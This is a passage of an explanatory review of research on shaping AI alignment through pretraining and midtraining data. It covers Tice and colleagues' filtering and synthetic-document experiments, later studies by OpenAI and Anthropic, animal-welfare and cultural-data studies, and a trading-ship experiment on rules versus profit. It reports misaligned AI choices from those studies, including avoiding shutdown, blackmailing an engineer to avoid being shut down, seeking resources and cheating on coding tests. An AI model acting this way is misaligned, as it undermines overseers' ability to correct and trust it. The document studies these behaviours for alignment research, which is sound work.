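The researchers took the unfiltered model from *Deep Ignorance* and added a new midtraining stage. The filter deleted any document that contained a term such as "HAL 9000", "OpenAI" or "large language models", or that combined a word such as "robot" with a negative word such as "dangerous". It removed 9.3 per cent of the pretraining data, which the researchers replaced with repeats of other documents. They wanted to miss as little writing about AI as possible, so they accepted that the filter would also delete a lot of ordinary writing about software, biology and the military.

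To test the models, Claude Opus 4.5 wrote 4,174 questions based on texts about AI safety. Each question describes a situation and offers two actions, one aligned and one misaligned. In one question, an AI designing its successor can make the successor loyal to the developers' goals or to "your own values". The misaligned action always offers some practical advantage, such as more resources or a way to avoid being shut down.

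Of these questions, 2,671 came from articles, blog posts and podcasts. For each one, language models wrote an average of about 2,800 documents of each kind, in forms ranging from news reports to film summaries. A typical document describes an AI in a similar situation, which action it takes and why it rejects the other. The researchers generated no documents for the remaining 1,503 questions, which came from a textbook.

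### How often the models chose the misaligned action

The researchers first tested the base models, before any post-training. They put every question in four wordings and with the options in both orders.

| Model | Misaligned choices, article questions | Misaligned choices, textbook questions |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 45% | 40% |
| Filtered | 31% | 22% |
| Misalignment upsampled | 51% | 40% |
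| Alignment upsampled | 9% | 6% |

The misalignment-upsampled model's rate of misaligned choices on the article questions rose from 45 to 51 per cent, but guessing would give 50 per cent, so the model didn't prefer misaligned actions. The rise could simply mean that its answers were closer to random, and there was no rise on the textbook questions. Two other models, which received such documents only near the end of training, provide better evidence that the documents can do harm. They chose the misaligned action in 67 and 74 per cent of article questions and in 60 and 68 per cent of textbook questions, well above chance.

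The unfiltered model favoured one answer position more than the other models did, much as OLMo-2 favoured the first or last country. Such a bias pulls the score towards 50 per cent whatever the model has learned about AI, so it could explain part of the gap between the unfiltered model's 45 per cent and the other models' scores. It could not explain a rate as low as 9 per cent.

### Adding good examples and removing bad ones

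Removing over 9 per cent of the pretraining data lowered the rate of misaligned choices on article questions by 14 percentage points, while adding aligned documents equal to about 1 per cent of the data lowered it by 36 points. Doing both lowered the rate to 4 per cent, only slightly better than adding the documents alone.

One explanation is that, after deletion, a model has seen almost nothing about AIs under temptation and has to choose on some other basis, perhaps what people do in similar situations. An aligned document usually describes the tempting action, the reasons for it and the AI's decision against it. This makes it a distinguishing case, in which the useful action and the aligned action differ and the text shows which one the AI takes. Such cases seem to be scarce in natural text. Tice and colleagues labelled 529 documents by hand and found that natural writing about well-behaved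 AI was rare. Adding 1 per cent may therefore have made these cases many times more frequent.

The comparison is not quite fair to filtering, however. The added documents dealt with the same situations as the article questions, while the filter was a crude list of terms that also removed a lot of other text. The results show that a targeted addition can do more than a broad deletion, but not that good examples always matter more than bad ones.

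In the comments on the December 2025 version of *Alignment Pretraining*, one reader argued that filtering also removes most of the information about which AI actions people consider bad. A model trained without this information might exploit a flawed reward less often at first. But if training eventually rewarded it for doing so, it would lack the context to treat the exploit as an isolated fault and might become more broadly misaligned. The researchers replied that they did not expect to recommend filtering. They worried that a model lacking information about misalignment would be worse at helping with alignment research and advising policymakers.

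### What remained after post-training

Tice and colleagues then gave all the models the same post-training, with about 2.15 million example conversations followed by about 270,000 comparisons of better and worse answers. They tested the models with a system prompt (a standing instruction at the start of a conversation) that told the model it was a helpful, honest and harmless AI assistant. They also varied when they added the documents during training. All the rates below are for article questions.

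| Documents added | Base model | After post-training |
|---|---|---|
| None | 45% | 34% |
| None, with AI text filtered out | 31% | 28% |
| Aligned, throughout | 9% | 9% |
| Aligned, in midtraining only | 6% | 14% |
| Aligned, after midtraining | 1% | 9% |
| Misaligned, throughout | 51% | 21% |
| Misaligned, in midtraining only | 67% | 42% |
| Misaligned, after midtraining | 74% | 43% |

After post-training, the aligned documents still made a large difference, 9 per cent compared with 34. The effect of filtering shrank to 6 points, so the AI text that occurs naturally on the web mattered much less by then, which partly supports the AI Futures Project's view.

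Adding aligned documents only in midtraining, roughly the last 10 per cent of training, achieved about four fifths of the reduction with a tenth as many synthetic tokens. The "after midtraining" models trained for 1 billion further tokens, half of them synthetic, and achieved practically all of the reduction. These documents would be a tiny share of the whole corpus, but they made up half of the data in that short stage, when they could influence the model most.

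This result depends on the system prompt, though. Without one, the unfiltered model chose the misaligned action 35 per cent of the time, compared with 13 per cent for the model with aligned documents throughout training and 24 per cent for the model with them only in midtraining. Adding the documents only in midtraining therefore gave about half the benefit of including them throughout.

Surprisingly, the model that had misaligned documents throughout its training ended at 21 per cent, well below the 34 per cent of the model that had none. Such documents can still do harm, since the two models that received them late in training stayed above 40 per cent. The December version of the study also added them only in midtraining, and after post-training that model did worse than the unfiltered one (60 per cent compared with 46, without a system prompt).

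The amount of text differed along with the timing, so either could have caused the reversal. The model's misalignment rate had begun to fall early in midtraining, while the share of misaligned documents stayed the same. Tice and colleagues have no clear explanation for this. They trained only one model per condition, at about $35,000 each, so they could not measure how much the results vary by chance between training runs.

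Two other public models, OLMo-2 7B and Olmo 3 7B, scored 8 and 13 per cent with the same system prompt, without any of these documents. Both had much more training overall, so these results don't contradict the experiment. But they show that ordinary training can reach similar rates on this test, and that 34 per cent is a weak baseline.

Training on the aligned documents reduced general ability slightly, lowering the average score on seven standard tests by 2 to 4 percentage points. *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (2026) found no obvious loss from introducing other kinds of safety data early in a training run of 600 billion tokens.

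Resistance to later training is less certain. In the December version, 120 million tokens of harmless fine-tuning undid most of what post-training had achieved for the unfiltered and misalignment-upsampled models, and the researchers concluded that models drift back towards what they learned earlier. With new models and 728 million tokens of such fine-tuning, they no longer found this drift. All four models were also susceptible to *emergent misalignment*, in which training on narrowly harmful material, such as bad medical advice, makes a model behave badly in general. The aligned documents gave no consistent protection against it.

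### How bad data can make correction easier

Tice and colleagues suggest that the reversal may resemble a result on toxic language. In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained models of 1 billion parameters on a fixed amount of clean web text plus posts from 4chan, a forum with a lot of abusive content. The posts made up between 0 and 25 per cent of the data. The models then continued several thousand prompts, and an automatic rater scored the toxicity of the results from 0 to 100.

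| Correction | Toxicity with no 4chan text | Toxicity with 10% 4chan text |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 |
| Prompt asking for respectful text | 32.1 | 29.1 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 |
| Fine-tuning on demonstrations | 39.3 | 37.6 |
| Training on comparisons of answers | 38.9 | 27.5 |

The model trained on 4chan posts was more toxic than the model trained without them before correction, but less toxic after every kind of correction. The advantage ranged from under 2 points for demonstrations to 20 for weak steering. Steered models became more toxic again when the share of 4chan text rose above 10 per cent, although they remained less toxic than the steered model trained without any.

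Li and colleagues explain this through superposition, the overlap between the directions of different features. They define the *entanglement* of feature *i* as its largest overlap with any other feature,

E<sub>i</sub> = max<sub>j≠i</sub> |v<sub>i</sub> · v<sub>j</sub>|,

where each *v* is a direction of length 1. If E<sub>i</sub> is close to 1, then pushing the network away from feature *i* also disturbs some other feature almost as much. In very small networks with 12 features and only 4 dimensions, features from rare data were more entangled than the rest, and they became less so as the researchers added data. A model that has seen little toxic text might likewise mix toxicity up with unrelated concepts, so that suppressing one damages the others.

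The evidence from the larger models fits this account but is indirect. Probes for toxicity were on average only about 1 percentage point more accurate in the model trained on 25 per cent 4chan text than in the one trained on none, though more parts of the network gave very accurate probes. Steering caused less damage for a given reduction in toxicity when the training data included 4chan text. Weak steering of the model with 10 per cent 4chan text brought toxicity to 16.3 with a loss of 2.65 on ordinary text, while medium steering of the model with none left toxicity at 28.3 and raised the loss to 2.72.

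Perhaps long exposure to documents about misaligned AI similarly gave Tice and colleagues' model a clear representation of misaligned behaviour, which post-training could then suppress. Documents added late in training might have made misaligned choices more likely without producing such a representation. But the safety examples in the post-training data mostly concerned toxic and dangerous requests, so it is unclear what would have taught the model to suppress deception or power-seeking. Nobody has yet reported using probes to check for the representation.

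### Documents that resemble the test

The researchers wrote thousands of documents for each article question, so the most obvious objection is that the model may simply have learned the answers. Their main reply is that the rate on the textbook questions fell from 40 to 6 per cent. The researchers made no documents for those questions, so memorising particular answers can't explain the result.

The textbook questions still aren't very different from the others. The same model wrote both sets in the same format, and an AI safety textbook covers many of the same risks as articles on the subject. The test therefore shows generalisation to new questions of a familiar kind.

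In a harder test, Tice and colleagues added fiction to midtraining instead of the targeted documents. They first used classic novels, including *Huckleberry Finn*, rewritten to include a kind AI companion, and then 28,872 stories about a virtuous being with an invented name. Neither worked nearly as well as the targeted documents. A commenter on the December version took this as evidence that much of the main effect came from the targeted documents' similarity to the test questions. The researchers replied that the stories were far less dense, with perhaps a twentieth as much direct description of how the virtuous being should behave. In the later version, they acknowledge that similarity to the test may be the main reason for the difference. Separating the two explanations would require equally dense documents about unrelated situations.

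The multiple-choice format raises a different worry, because real decisions rarely come with two labelled options. Midtraining included a billion tokens of multiple-choice questions so that the models could handle the test. To check that the test questions measure what they should, Tice and colleagues gave them to GPT-5.2, which chose the misaligned action less than 1 per cent of the time as a helpful assistant and 99 per cent of the time when told to answer as a misaligned AI. Models with emergent misalignment also chose the misaligned action more often. These checks confirm that the right answers are clear and that the test can detect a serious fault. They can't establish that a model would act on the aligned option it picks, because it may recognise the approved answer without being disposed to behave that way. The researchers accept this limit and point out that models the size of theirs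 can't carry out long tasks.

### From answers to actions

OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (March 2026) describes three versions of a model about the size of o4-mini. One was trained on 230,000 of Tice and colleagues' aligned documents, another on the same number of misaligned documents, and the third on neither. All three then went through reinforcement learning on mathematics, coding and other reasoning tasks. They received no safety training, which might have hidden the effect of the documents.

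On the original multiple-choice questions, the three models ranked in the expected order, but their scores were closer together than in the first study. On most tests in ordinary conversation, the models trained on aligned and misaligned documents behaved similarly, and both did at least as well as the model trained on neither. On tests where the models acted as agents, such as coding tasks they could pass only by cheating, their average scores did not differ significantly.

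The conversational results suggest that what the documents were about mattered more than what the AI chose to do in them. OpenAI's researchers propose that any writing about misalignment makes such failures more salient to the model, so it later learns good behaviour from fewer examples. They cite Li and colleagues in support. They also mention a less welcome possibility, that the documents make a model better at noticing when it is being tested. The replication is limited because it used only 340 million tokens, added them only in midtraining, and left out the safety training that a real product would receive.

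Anthropic had more success with different documents. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) trained a model on stories of AIs behaving admirably and on documents about Claude's constitution, which describes the character and values Anthropic wants Claude to have. In a fictional scenario where the model could blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down, the rate of blackmail fell from 65 to 19 per cent, although the stories were not about blackmail or similar temptations. In other experiments with a smaller model, the improvement from constitution documents persisted through reinforcement learning aimed at making the model harmless.

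Kutasov and colleagues think Claude originally misbehaved because its safety training consisted mostly of conversations. When it had to act in an unfamiliar situation, they suggest, it behaved the way pretraining had taught it to expect an AI to behave in a dramatic story. This explanation is close to Turner's original idea. Consistent with it, Claude Sonnet 4 behaved worse in one test when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude.

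They also found that examples work better when they include reasons. Training on about 10,000 transcripts in which the assistant simply passed up temptations much like those in the test lowered misaligned behaviour only from 22 to 15 per cent. When the responses included more reasoning about ethics, the rate fell to about 3 per cent. Tice and colleagues' aligned documents also include reasons, so reasons alone can't explain the difference between Anthropic's results and OpenAI's. The later reinforcement learning could also explain it, since Anthropic rewarded harmless behaviour while OpenAI rewarded only correct solutions. No experiment has yet compared the two sets of documents under the same later training, and Anthropic has not published enough detail for outsiders to run one.

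*Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (Baines, Bostock and colleagues, 2026) found that a small share of conflicting demonstrations in later training could override the motive that midtraining had taught. The same problem would affect attempts to teach other values this way, as in *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026). Geodesic Research, the group behind Tice and colleagues' study, now describes alignment pretraining as "not a one-size-fits-all solution". It has moved from full pretraining runs to midtraining much larger models, which it then trains with reinforcement learning on agentic tasks to see whether the effect lasts.

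Another commenter on the December version doubted that this kind of training could address the main danger. On this view, an AI with goals of its own would seek power because power is useful for almost any goal, whether or not it had read about an AI doing so. Changing the stories would then remove misbehaviour that comes from imitation but not misbehaviour that comes from planning, which might appear only once a system had a real opportunity to take control. A 6.9-billion-parameter model's answers to two-option questions can't show which kind of misbehaviour is present.

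## Animal welfare and minority cultures in training data

Language models learn about animals' interests only from what people write. Some advocates for animals argue that models will neglect these interests because so little text discusses them. They say a model may have learned that farm animals can suffer but mention it only when a question contains a phrase such as "animal welfare". If someone asks how to run a farm more efficiently, they argue, the model will leave out suffering because text about farming seldom makes the connection. One advocate asked ChatGPT to compare an invented animal, the trepybozaur, with another animal. ChatGPT discussed the taste of the meat, culture and the environment, and mentioned suffering only when a prompt mentioned intelligence. The same argument applies to people with little access to the internet, who appear in training text mainly when others write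 about them.

Neglecting an interest is different from considering it and deciding that it counts for little or nothing. More text about animals might correct neglect, but it would not settle the disagreement over how much weight animals should get.

### Rare text and common attitudes

In *Speciesist bias in AI*, Hagendorff, Bossert and colleagues (2022) argue that AI systems learn *speciesism* (treating individuals worse because of their species) from data in which it is common. They argue that image data misrepresent reality, because standard collections mostly show pigs, cows and hens outdoors, while most of these animals live in crowded sheds. They accept that text data often represent majority attitudes accurately, but they object to those attitudes.

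The researchers tested the claim about images on 100 photographs each of free-range hens, factory-farmed hens, free-range pigs and factory-farmed pigs. All five image classifiers were less accurate on the factory-farm pictures, by 21 to 46 percentage points in four of them and by less in the fifth. This resembles the Waterbirds result, with a meadow background as the shortcut. But the researchers supported their claim of bias in the training images with examples rather than counts, and photographs taken inside sheds may be harder to classify for other reasons, such as poor light.

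Their evidence on text is about associations. In word representations learned from Wikipedia and news, farmed animals were closer to words such as "ugly" and "hate", and pets to "cute" and "love". When asked what pigs are good for, GPT-3 answered "pork, bacon, ham, sausages", though the prompt steered it towards such answers by listing wool and meat as uses of sheep in one of its examples. Delphi, a model trained on people's moral judgements, rated killing a dog as wrong, killing a pig as okay, and killing a pig on the street as cruel.

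If these answers come from a shortage of training text, the scarce text is the kind in which a pig's interests change what someone decides to do. A general shortage of text about pigs can't explain them, because a model needs a good deal of such text to learn about bacon and slaughterhouses.

No one seems to have counted the text about animal welfare in a pretraining corpus. The researchers' summary of *Alignment midtraining for animals* says there is "orders of magnitude less data" about the welfare of animals and digital minds than about human welfare, but it gives no figures.

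In *Value Imprint*, Obi, Pant and colleagues (2024) labelled 6,501 items of post-training data, drawn from an Anthropic dataset of human preferences, by the main value each expressed. Seeking information was the most common value, at 37 per cent, and the combined category of justice, human rights and animal rights was the least common, at 3.1 per cent. A classifier trained on these labels assigned that category to 1.76 per cent of the full Anthropic dataset, 0.17 per cent of a set of GPT-4 answers and 0.04 per cent of an OpenAI dataset.

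These figures support the claim that such topics are rare in post-training, but they don't measure animal topics separately. The category also includes slavery and privacy, and a question about caring for a sick pet might be counted under empathy instead. The smallest figure is also unreliable because it corresponds to only about 8 of 19,578 items, and the classifier was wrong in 16 per cent of the cases that people checked.

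### Recognising a harm and judging it

A model might notice animals' interests and still give them little weight. In *Speciesism in AI*, Jotautaitė, Caviola and colleagues (2025) gave 17 models 1,003 statements, including one from someone happy with their new pigskin jacket. On average, the models classified 86 per cent of the statements as speciesist but only 34 per cent as morally wrong. The researchers conclude that the problem is "evaluative rather than epistemic", meaning that the models recognise speciesism but often don't condemn it.

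This is good evidence that the models represent the concept. It is weaker evidence about whether they neglect it, because the question used the word "speciesist", and a model that can apply the word when asked may never raise the subject unprompted. The 34 per cent figure measures error only if one accepts that all the statements describe something wrong. The models' judgements followed Western custom fairly closely, condemning 49 per cent of the statements about fur and 28 per cent of those about meat.

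Other tests in the study varied the interests at stake. Seven models had to choose which of two sinking boats to save, and they nearly always saved one human over as many as 100 dogs or pigs. They chose the human more consistently than American adults did in an earlier study. This pattern is consistent with either giving animals very little weight or following a rule that humans always come first.

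A second set of choices counts against the simple rule. When a human and a chimpanzee had the same illness and the same mental capacities, all seven models were indifferent about which to save, while people favoured the human. When the chimpanzee had the greater mental capacities, five of the seven models favoured it. So the models' answers depended heavily on mental capacity, at least when the question drew attention to it. Jotautaitė and colleagues speculate that the training text and human-centred alignment methods both shape these judgements.

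### Three thousand documents about animal welfare

Changing the training data tests its effect more directly. In *Alignment midtraining for animals*, Jasmine Brazilek and Miles Tidmarsh trained Llama 3.1 8B, a model with 8 billion parameters, on about 3,000 synthetic documents that imitate policy memos, research abstracts and news reports. The documents claim, often with made-up statistics, that attention to welfare leads to better results and that well-trained AI assistants come to care about animals and other non-human beings of their own accord. They never tell the reader to care about animals. Every document in this stage covered animal welfare, a topic that may be rare in the model's pretraining data.

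The researchers measured the effect with their own test, Animal Norms in Moral Assessment (ANIMA). In one of its 26 questions, a farmer asks how to plan the spraying of 1,200 acres of corn against aphids. A judge model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, marks each answer pass or fail on whichever of 13 criteria apply. One criterion tests for neglect by checking whether the answer mentions large harms to animals that the question did not raise. Another concerns the weight given to animals, and checks whether the answer avoids suggesting that some deserve less care because of their species or use. The final score averages these marks, so readers can't tell from a low score alone whether a model overlooked animals or gave them less weight than the designers would.

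For comparison, Brazilek and Tidmarsh trained the same model on a similar number of questions with compassionate answers. They then trained both versions on ordinary instruction data unrelated to animals.

| Ordinary examples added afterwards | ANIMA score after documents | ANIMA score after questions and answers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76.8% | 40.4% |
| 2,500 | 47.9% | 41.7% |
| 5,000 | 52.2% | 51.7% |

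The first row overstates the advantage of documents as a format. The model learned from every token of the documents but only from the answers in the other dataset, so it trained on 27 times as many relevant tokens from the documents (5.12 million versus 0.19 million). The two datasets also differed in content.

In a fairer comparison, the researchers trained a control model on documents about urban density that were made in the same way, then trained both models on 5,000 unrelated questions and answers. The model trained on animal documents scored 55.7 per cent and the control 44.8 per cent. This 11-point gain is much smaller than the 36 points in the first comparison, but it is better evidence that the subject of the documents mattered. It also suggests that ordinary training did not completely erase the effect. In the table, the advantage of documents over questions and answers disappears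 partly because the second model's score rose.

General instruction data raised Llama 3.1 8B's ANIMA score from only 10.2 per cent to between 17 and 20 per cent. That rise has little to do with animals, so part of any ANIMA score reflects the ability to give a sensible answer at all.

Another problem is that the judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, also wrote the training documents. When three models wrote documents from the same template, the Gemini documents led to a score of 46.7 per cent, compared with 38.4 for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 37.3 for Grok 4 Fast. The researchers suggest that Gemini wrote better training data, but the judge may also have preferred answers in its own style. Such a preference wouldn't explain the gain over the urban-density control, assuming Gemini wrote those documents too, but the possibility makes the comparison between generators hard to interpret.

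The animal documents also raised scores on a short test of compassion towards humans, with questions about a homeless person outside an office and a transgender daughter, and some of the gain remained after a little further instruction training. Brazilek and Tidmarsh take this as evidence that the model learned a general kind of compassion, since the documents concerned only animals. But the documents also described what AI assistants are like, so the model might have learned that assistants are kind and applied this to humans without generalising from animals. In a separate experiment, documents that linked compassion to AI assistants raised ANIMA scores more than welfare documents that never mentioned AI. The training also had less welcome effects, as the model deferred less to users and gave less practical advice than the control.

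### Helpfulness training and coding training

Developers normally follow midtraining with much more post-training than this. In *Helpfulness Hurts*, Seawell, Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026) tested whether the subject of that post-training affects how much of the earlier training's effect remains. They started from a Llama 3.1 8B model already trained on 3,000 documents about animals. They trained one copy on 5,000 general requests and answers from Dolly, a Databricks dataset, and another on 5,000 coding exercises. They also trained two copies by reinforcement learning, using 1,500 prompts each. ANIMA had grown by then, and the main results come from its 30 English questions.

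| Later training | ANIMA, English | ANIMA, other languages | Control questions, English |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60.2% | 38.6% | 56% |
| Helpfulness demonstrations | 35.7% | 22.9% | 22% |
| Coding demonstrations | 65.2% | 48.6% | 78% |
| Helpfulness reinforcement learning | 15.4% | – | – |
| Coding reinforcement learning | 30.3% | – | – |

The difference between the two sets of demonstrations is too large to be due to chance in the choice of questions. Its 95 per cent confidence interval runs from 19 to 40 points, and it also appears in languages that neither set contained. The small rise after coding demonstrations was not statistically significant in English. Reinforcement learning lowered both scores far below the starting point, so coding preserved the effects of earlier training only when it was taught through demonstrations. The two reinforcement-learning runs differed in both their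 prompts and their reward models (the systems that grade answers during training), and either could have caused the gap between them.

Seawell and colleagues interpret the fall as a loss of compassion, but the control questions suggest a broader problem. These questions test whether a model withholds moral concern from things with no plausible capacity for feeling. A model that had lost only its concern for animals should score no lower on them, but the score fell from 56 to 22 per cent after training on Dolly. The Dolly-trained model also produced some gibberish in two of 20 answers the researchers inspected, while the other two models produced none. The researchers acknowledge both results, along with known errors in the Dolly data.

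Shorter answers could also explain part of the fall. In one question, a farmer is considering a cull of wild horses. The Dolly-trained model recommended only culling and fencing, with a rough cost, and scored zero. The coding-trained model also put culling first, but it covered ethical concerns, fertility control and adoption too, and scored 100 per cent. Most of the criteria require an answer to mention something, so a longer answer has more chances to pass. The researchers say the judge may be biased by length, but they don't report a comparison between answers of similar length. Length can't be the whole explanation, because some long answers from the Dolly-trained model also scored zero, including a rambling answer in a separate moral reasoning test about a grandmother with dementia.

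In a run of that separate test with only its 67 English questions, the coding-trained model scored 71.9 per cent and the Dolly-trained model 46.4. In another run that added Hindi and Malay, the gap on the English questions was only 2.8 points. Adding languages shouldn't affect the English answers. Until someone explains the difference, the claim that helpfulness training damages moral reasoning in general has little support.

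Both studies come from Compassion Aligned Machine Learning, an organisation that wants models to care about animals. It wrote the documents, helped to design the test and ran the experiments. Its researchers have published results that don't favour their method, and they have released models and data for others to check. But no one has validated the judge against human experts, and all the results come from one 8B model. The test's scores can also differ from its designers' judgement. The coding-trained model scored zero for suggesting three deli sandwiches, two of them with meat, though Seawell and colleagues defend that answer as a suitable response to a business question.

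### Is a missing value an eroded one?

Seawell and colleagues conclude from these results that helpfulness training data may erode any value absent from it. Absence alone can't be the cause, because concern for animals was presumably even rarer in the coding exercises, and the model trained on them kept its score.

The researchers suggest that helpfulness training changes the same internal features that the animal documents had changed, while coding uses others. They didn't examine those features, but the way training works makes a version of this plausible. Suppose someone asks how to control feral horses, and a midtrained model gives a high probability to a sentence about humane methods. If the demonstration discusses permits and costs instead, training makes that sentence less likely. This wouldn't happen in a coding exercise, where such a sentence would be unlikely anyway. On this account,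 examples weaken the value when it could have affected the answer but didn't. Such examples are a mild version of the conflicting demonstrations that can override a motive taught in midtraining.

Some results don't fit this account either. General instruction data raised ANIMA scores in two of Brazilek and Tidmarsh's experiments, although it presumably contained many answers that ignored animals. Reinforcement learning on coding prompts halved the score in the later study. In the earlier study, reinforcement learning for general helpfulness lowered the score little, although it apparently used the same reward model that was later in use when the score fell to 15.4 per cent. The effect depends on more than the subject of the training data.

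Researchers could test the explanation by removing from the helpfulness data every request where an animal's interests might matter, and comparing the result with removing the same number of random requests. If the explanation is right, only the first removal should protect the score. A third version could keep the requests that might affect animals but add a sentence about the animals to each answer.

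Even fine-tuning on text that favours animals can weaken a model's preference for animal welfare. Researchers at the same organisation fine-tuned two small base models on sets of 100 passages about animals, each about 140 characters long. They then measured whether each model gave higher probability to a prepared answer favouring animal welfare or to one favouring a competing interest. Both models tended to prefer the welfare answer before fine-tuning. Most of the sets weakened this preference in Llama 3.2 1B, including many written in a style meant to encourage concern. Passages that stated a moral duty or described severe injuries led to a stronger preference for the welfare answer than matched passages without these features, while hedged statements and concrete physical details led to a weaker one.

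The researchers think that a few narrow passages displaced part of a broader attitude learned from a huge and varied corpus. This is possible, though any narrow fine-tuning might have had the same effect, and the larger model, Mistral 7B, was more stable. Both prepared answers in each pair discussed the animals' suffering, so the test couldn't detect whether a model would overlook it. The initial preference did show that these base models tended to give animals considerable weight once they were under discussion.

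### Counting cultures in a corpus

Researchers studying culture can count how often a corpus mentions each culture, whereas the animal studies mostly assume such frequencies. Li, Goel and colleagues (2024), in *Attributing Culture-Conditioned Generations to Pretraining Corpora*, had OLMo-7B complete prompts such as "My neighbor is Japanese. At dinner, my neighbor probably likes to eat". They collected 300 completions about food and 300 about clothing for each of 110 cultures, then searched OLMo-7B's training corpus for the items the model had named.

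For each item, they calculated the share of the documents mentioning it that were also closely concerned with a given culture. If one culture's share was far higher than the others, they classed the item as *memorised* for that culture, as with biryani for India. Cultures that appeared in more documents had more memorised items, with a rank correlation of 0.67 for food and 0.54 for clothing. Squaring these figures gives a rough estimate that frequency explains about 45 per cent of the variation between cultures for food and 29 per cent for clothing.

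Even this may be too generous, because the method uses corpus counts to decide which items are memorised, which gives cultures with many documents an advantage. In a partial check, people born in eight of the cultures judged which items were typical of their own culture. Their answers agreed well with the method for clothing and moderately for food. But the eight included the United States, China and India, and seem to have included none of the 110 cultures with the least text.

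How common an item is in general affected the completions more visibly.

| | Food | Clothing |
|---|---|---|
| Cultures with at least one memorised item | 97 of 110 | 45 of 110 |
| Average share of completions with generic items, such as rice or jeans | 79.2% | 91.1% |
| Average share with memorised items | 4.1% | 0.8% |

Nearly all the generic clothes appeared in the corpus over 1,000 times as often as the memorised ones. This looks like the early frequency phase in country comparisons, where a model favours common names whatever the question. But almost any neighbour could plausibly be wearing jeans, so a generic answer doesn't show that the model failed to account for the culture. Describing a Korean neighbour as wearing a kimono is a clearer mistake. The more documents the corpus had about a culture's food or clothing, the more often that culture's items appeared in completions about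 other cultures, with correlations above 0.7.

Models can be less accurate about names that appear very often in training data. *On The Origin of Cultural Biases in Language Models* (2025) tested models on questions about entities from Arab and Western cultures. Accuracy was highest for names that appeared between about 1,000 and 100,000 times in a web corpus, and fell for both rarer and much more common names. The drop for very common names was steeper in Arabic, which led the researchers to examine names that are also ordinary words. Many occurrences of such a name carry no information about the entity.

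Models can still learn some facts that are rare in their training data. *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining* (2025) found that an OLMo model recalled frequent facts better in all 12 languages tested, but also got many rare facts right, mainly because it had learned them in another language. Text may also omit something because everyone in a culture knows it. *CARE* (2025) found that the usual advantage of asking about a culture in its own language shrank, and sometimes reversed, for social norms and common knowledge. The paper suggests that native speakers often leave such things unstated, much as writers seldom mention that bananas are yellow.

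Models also fail to use cultural knowledge they have. *TALES* (2025) studied stories set in India and found that models answered 77 per cent of direct questions about cultural details correctly in English, yet misrepresented such details when they wrote stories. More text about the culture may not correct this, because the failure is in using the information. *The Culture Funnel* (2026) fine-tuned the multilingual model TinyAya Global on two sets of cultural data. The model's average score with English prompts was 0.386 before fine-tuning, and 0.388 and 0.385 afterwards.

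## The trading-ship experiment on rules and profit

Later training eroded some models' concern for animals, but it is hard to tell why, because nobody can calculate the right answer to a question about culling wild horses. Baines and colleagues therefore invented a world in which a model assigns crews to trading voyages. A short program can work out which crew a charter of rules requires and which crew would bring the most profit, so the researchers could control how often these were different crews in training, and then measure whether the model followed the rules or pursued profit.

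### Two ways to choose a crew

Under the charter, a crew qualifies for a voyage only if its skill is at least equal to the voyage's difficulty, it has made fewer than three voyages that week, and it has any specialty the voyage requires. Among the qualified crews, the voyage goes to the one with the fewest voyages that year. Ties go to the crew that has waited longest, then to the one with more deferrals that quarter, then to the one with the lower registry number. The charter never mentions cost. The payment for each voyage is fixed, so a dispatcher who wants the most profit picks the crew with the lowest total quote.

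In one training example, a voyage needs three sailors for five days, has a difficulty of 4 and requires experience with tides. All five crews have that experience, and none has reached the weekly limit.

| Crew | Skill | Total quote |
|---|---|---|
| Kest | 5 | 405 coins |
| Uvara | 2 | 510 coins |
| Ilyan | 3 | 795 coins |
| Jorra | 2 | 815 coins |
| Aldren | 3 | 890 coins |

Kest is the only crew with enough skill and also the cheapest, so both motives lead to choosing it. If Kest charged 200 coins more, the profit motive would lead to choosing Uvara, while the charter would still require Kest, making this a distinguishing case. In the test cases, the crew required by the charter cost on average about 1.5 times as much as the cheapest crew.

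### Three stages of training

In the first stage, midtraining, each model except the control trained on synthetic documents about automated dispatchers, such as manuals, incident reports and newspaper articles. One set described dispatchers who follow the charter, and the other described dispatchers who maximise profit. Both sets were based on the same list of titles and formats, which was written by a model that had been shown neither rule, so the sets differed little except in the dispatchers' motive. The largest model, GLM-4.5-Air, has 110 billion parameters and in the main experiments trained on 190 million tokens of these documents, mixed with an equal amount of ordinary text. The control model trained only on ordinary text.

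The second stage was general instruction tuning on 100 million tokens unrelated to ships. In the third, the models trained on 8,192 examples of the task, with answers that only named a crew. In the basic version, both motives led to the same answer in every example, so the examples taught the models how to assign crews but contained no evidence about which motive to follow.

The researchers then tested the models on cases where the motives conflict. The model midtrained on the charter followed it 90 per cent of the time, and the model midtrained on profit chose the cheapest crew 92 per cent of the time. Because the examples fit both motives, the documents determined which one each model usually followed.

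### Replacing 164 examples

Baines and colleagues next replaced 164 of the 8,192 examples (2 per cent) with cases in which the motives conflict and the answer follows one of them. In the table, the first figure is the share of GLM-4.5-Air's test choices that followed the charter, and the second is the share that followed profit. The remaining answers named another crew or were unreadable.

| Midtraining documents | No conflicting examples | 164 examples favour profit | 164 examples favour the charter |
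|---|---|---|---|
| Charter | 90% / 7% | 13% / 82% | 92% / 5% |
| Neither | 37% / 55% | 5% / 92% | 77% / 9% |
| Profit | 5% / 92% | 0% / 62% | 38% / 46% |

With 164 examples against its motive, the charter-trained model followed the charter 13 per cent of the time, down from 90, and the profit-trained model chose profit 46 per cent of the time, down from 92. The profit-trained model still chose profit slightly more often than the charter, although the paper says that the preference reversed in both directions. Its lead over the control in choosing profit stayed at 37 points, while the charter-trained model's lead in following the charter shrank from 53 points to 8.

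GLM-4.5-Air's resistance in the profit direction was an exception. In Gemma 3 27B, a smaller model from Google, the profit documents' lead over the control fell from 37 points to 6. With 164 examples favouring profit, the charter-trained Gemma followed the charter less often than the control (5 per cent compared with 10). Training GLM-4.5-Air on 1 billion tokens about the charter instead of 190 million helped only a little, raising the share of cases in which it followed the charter after the same change from 13 per cent to 17.

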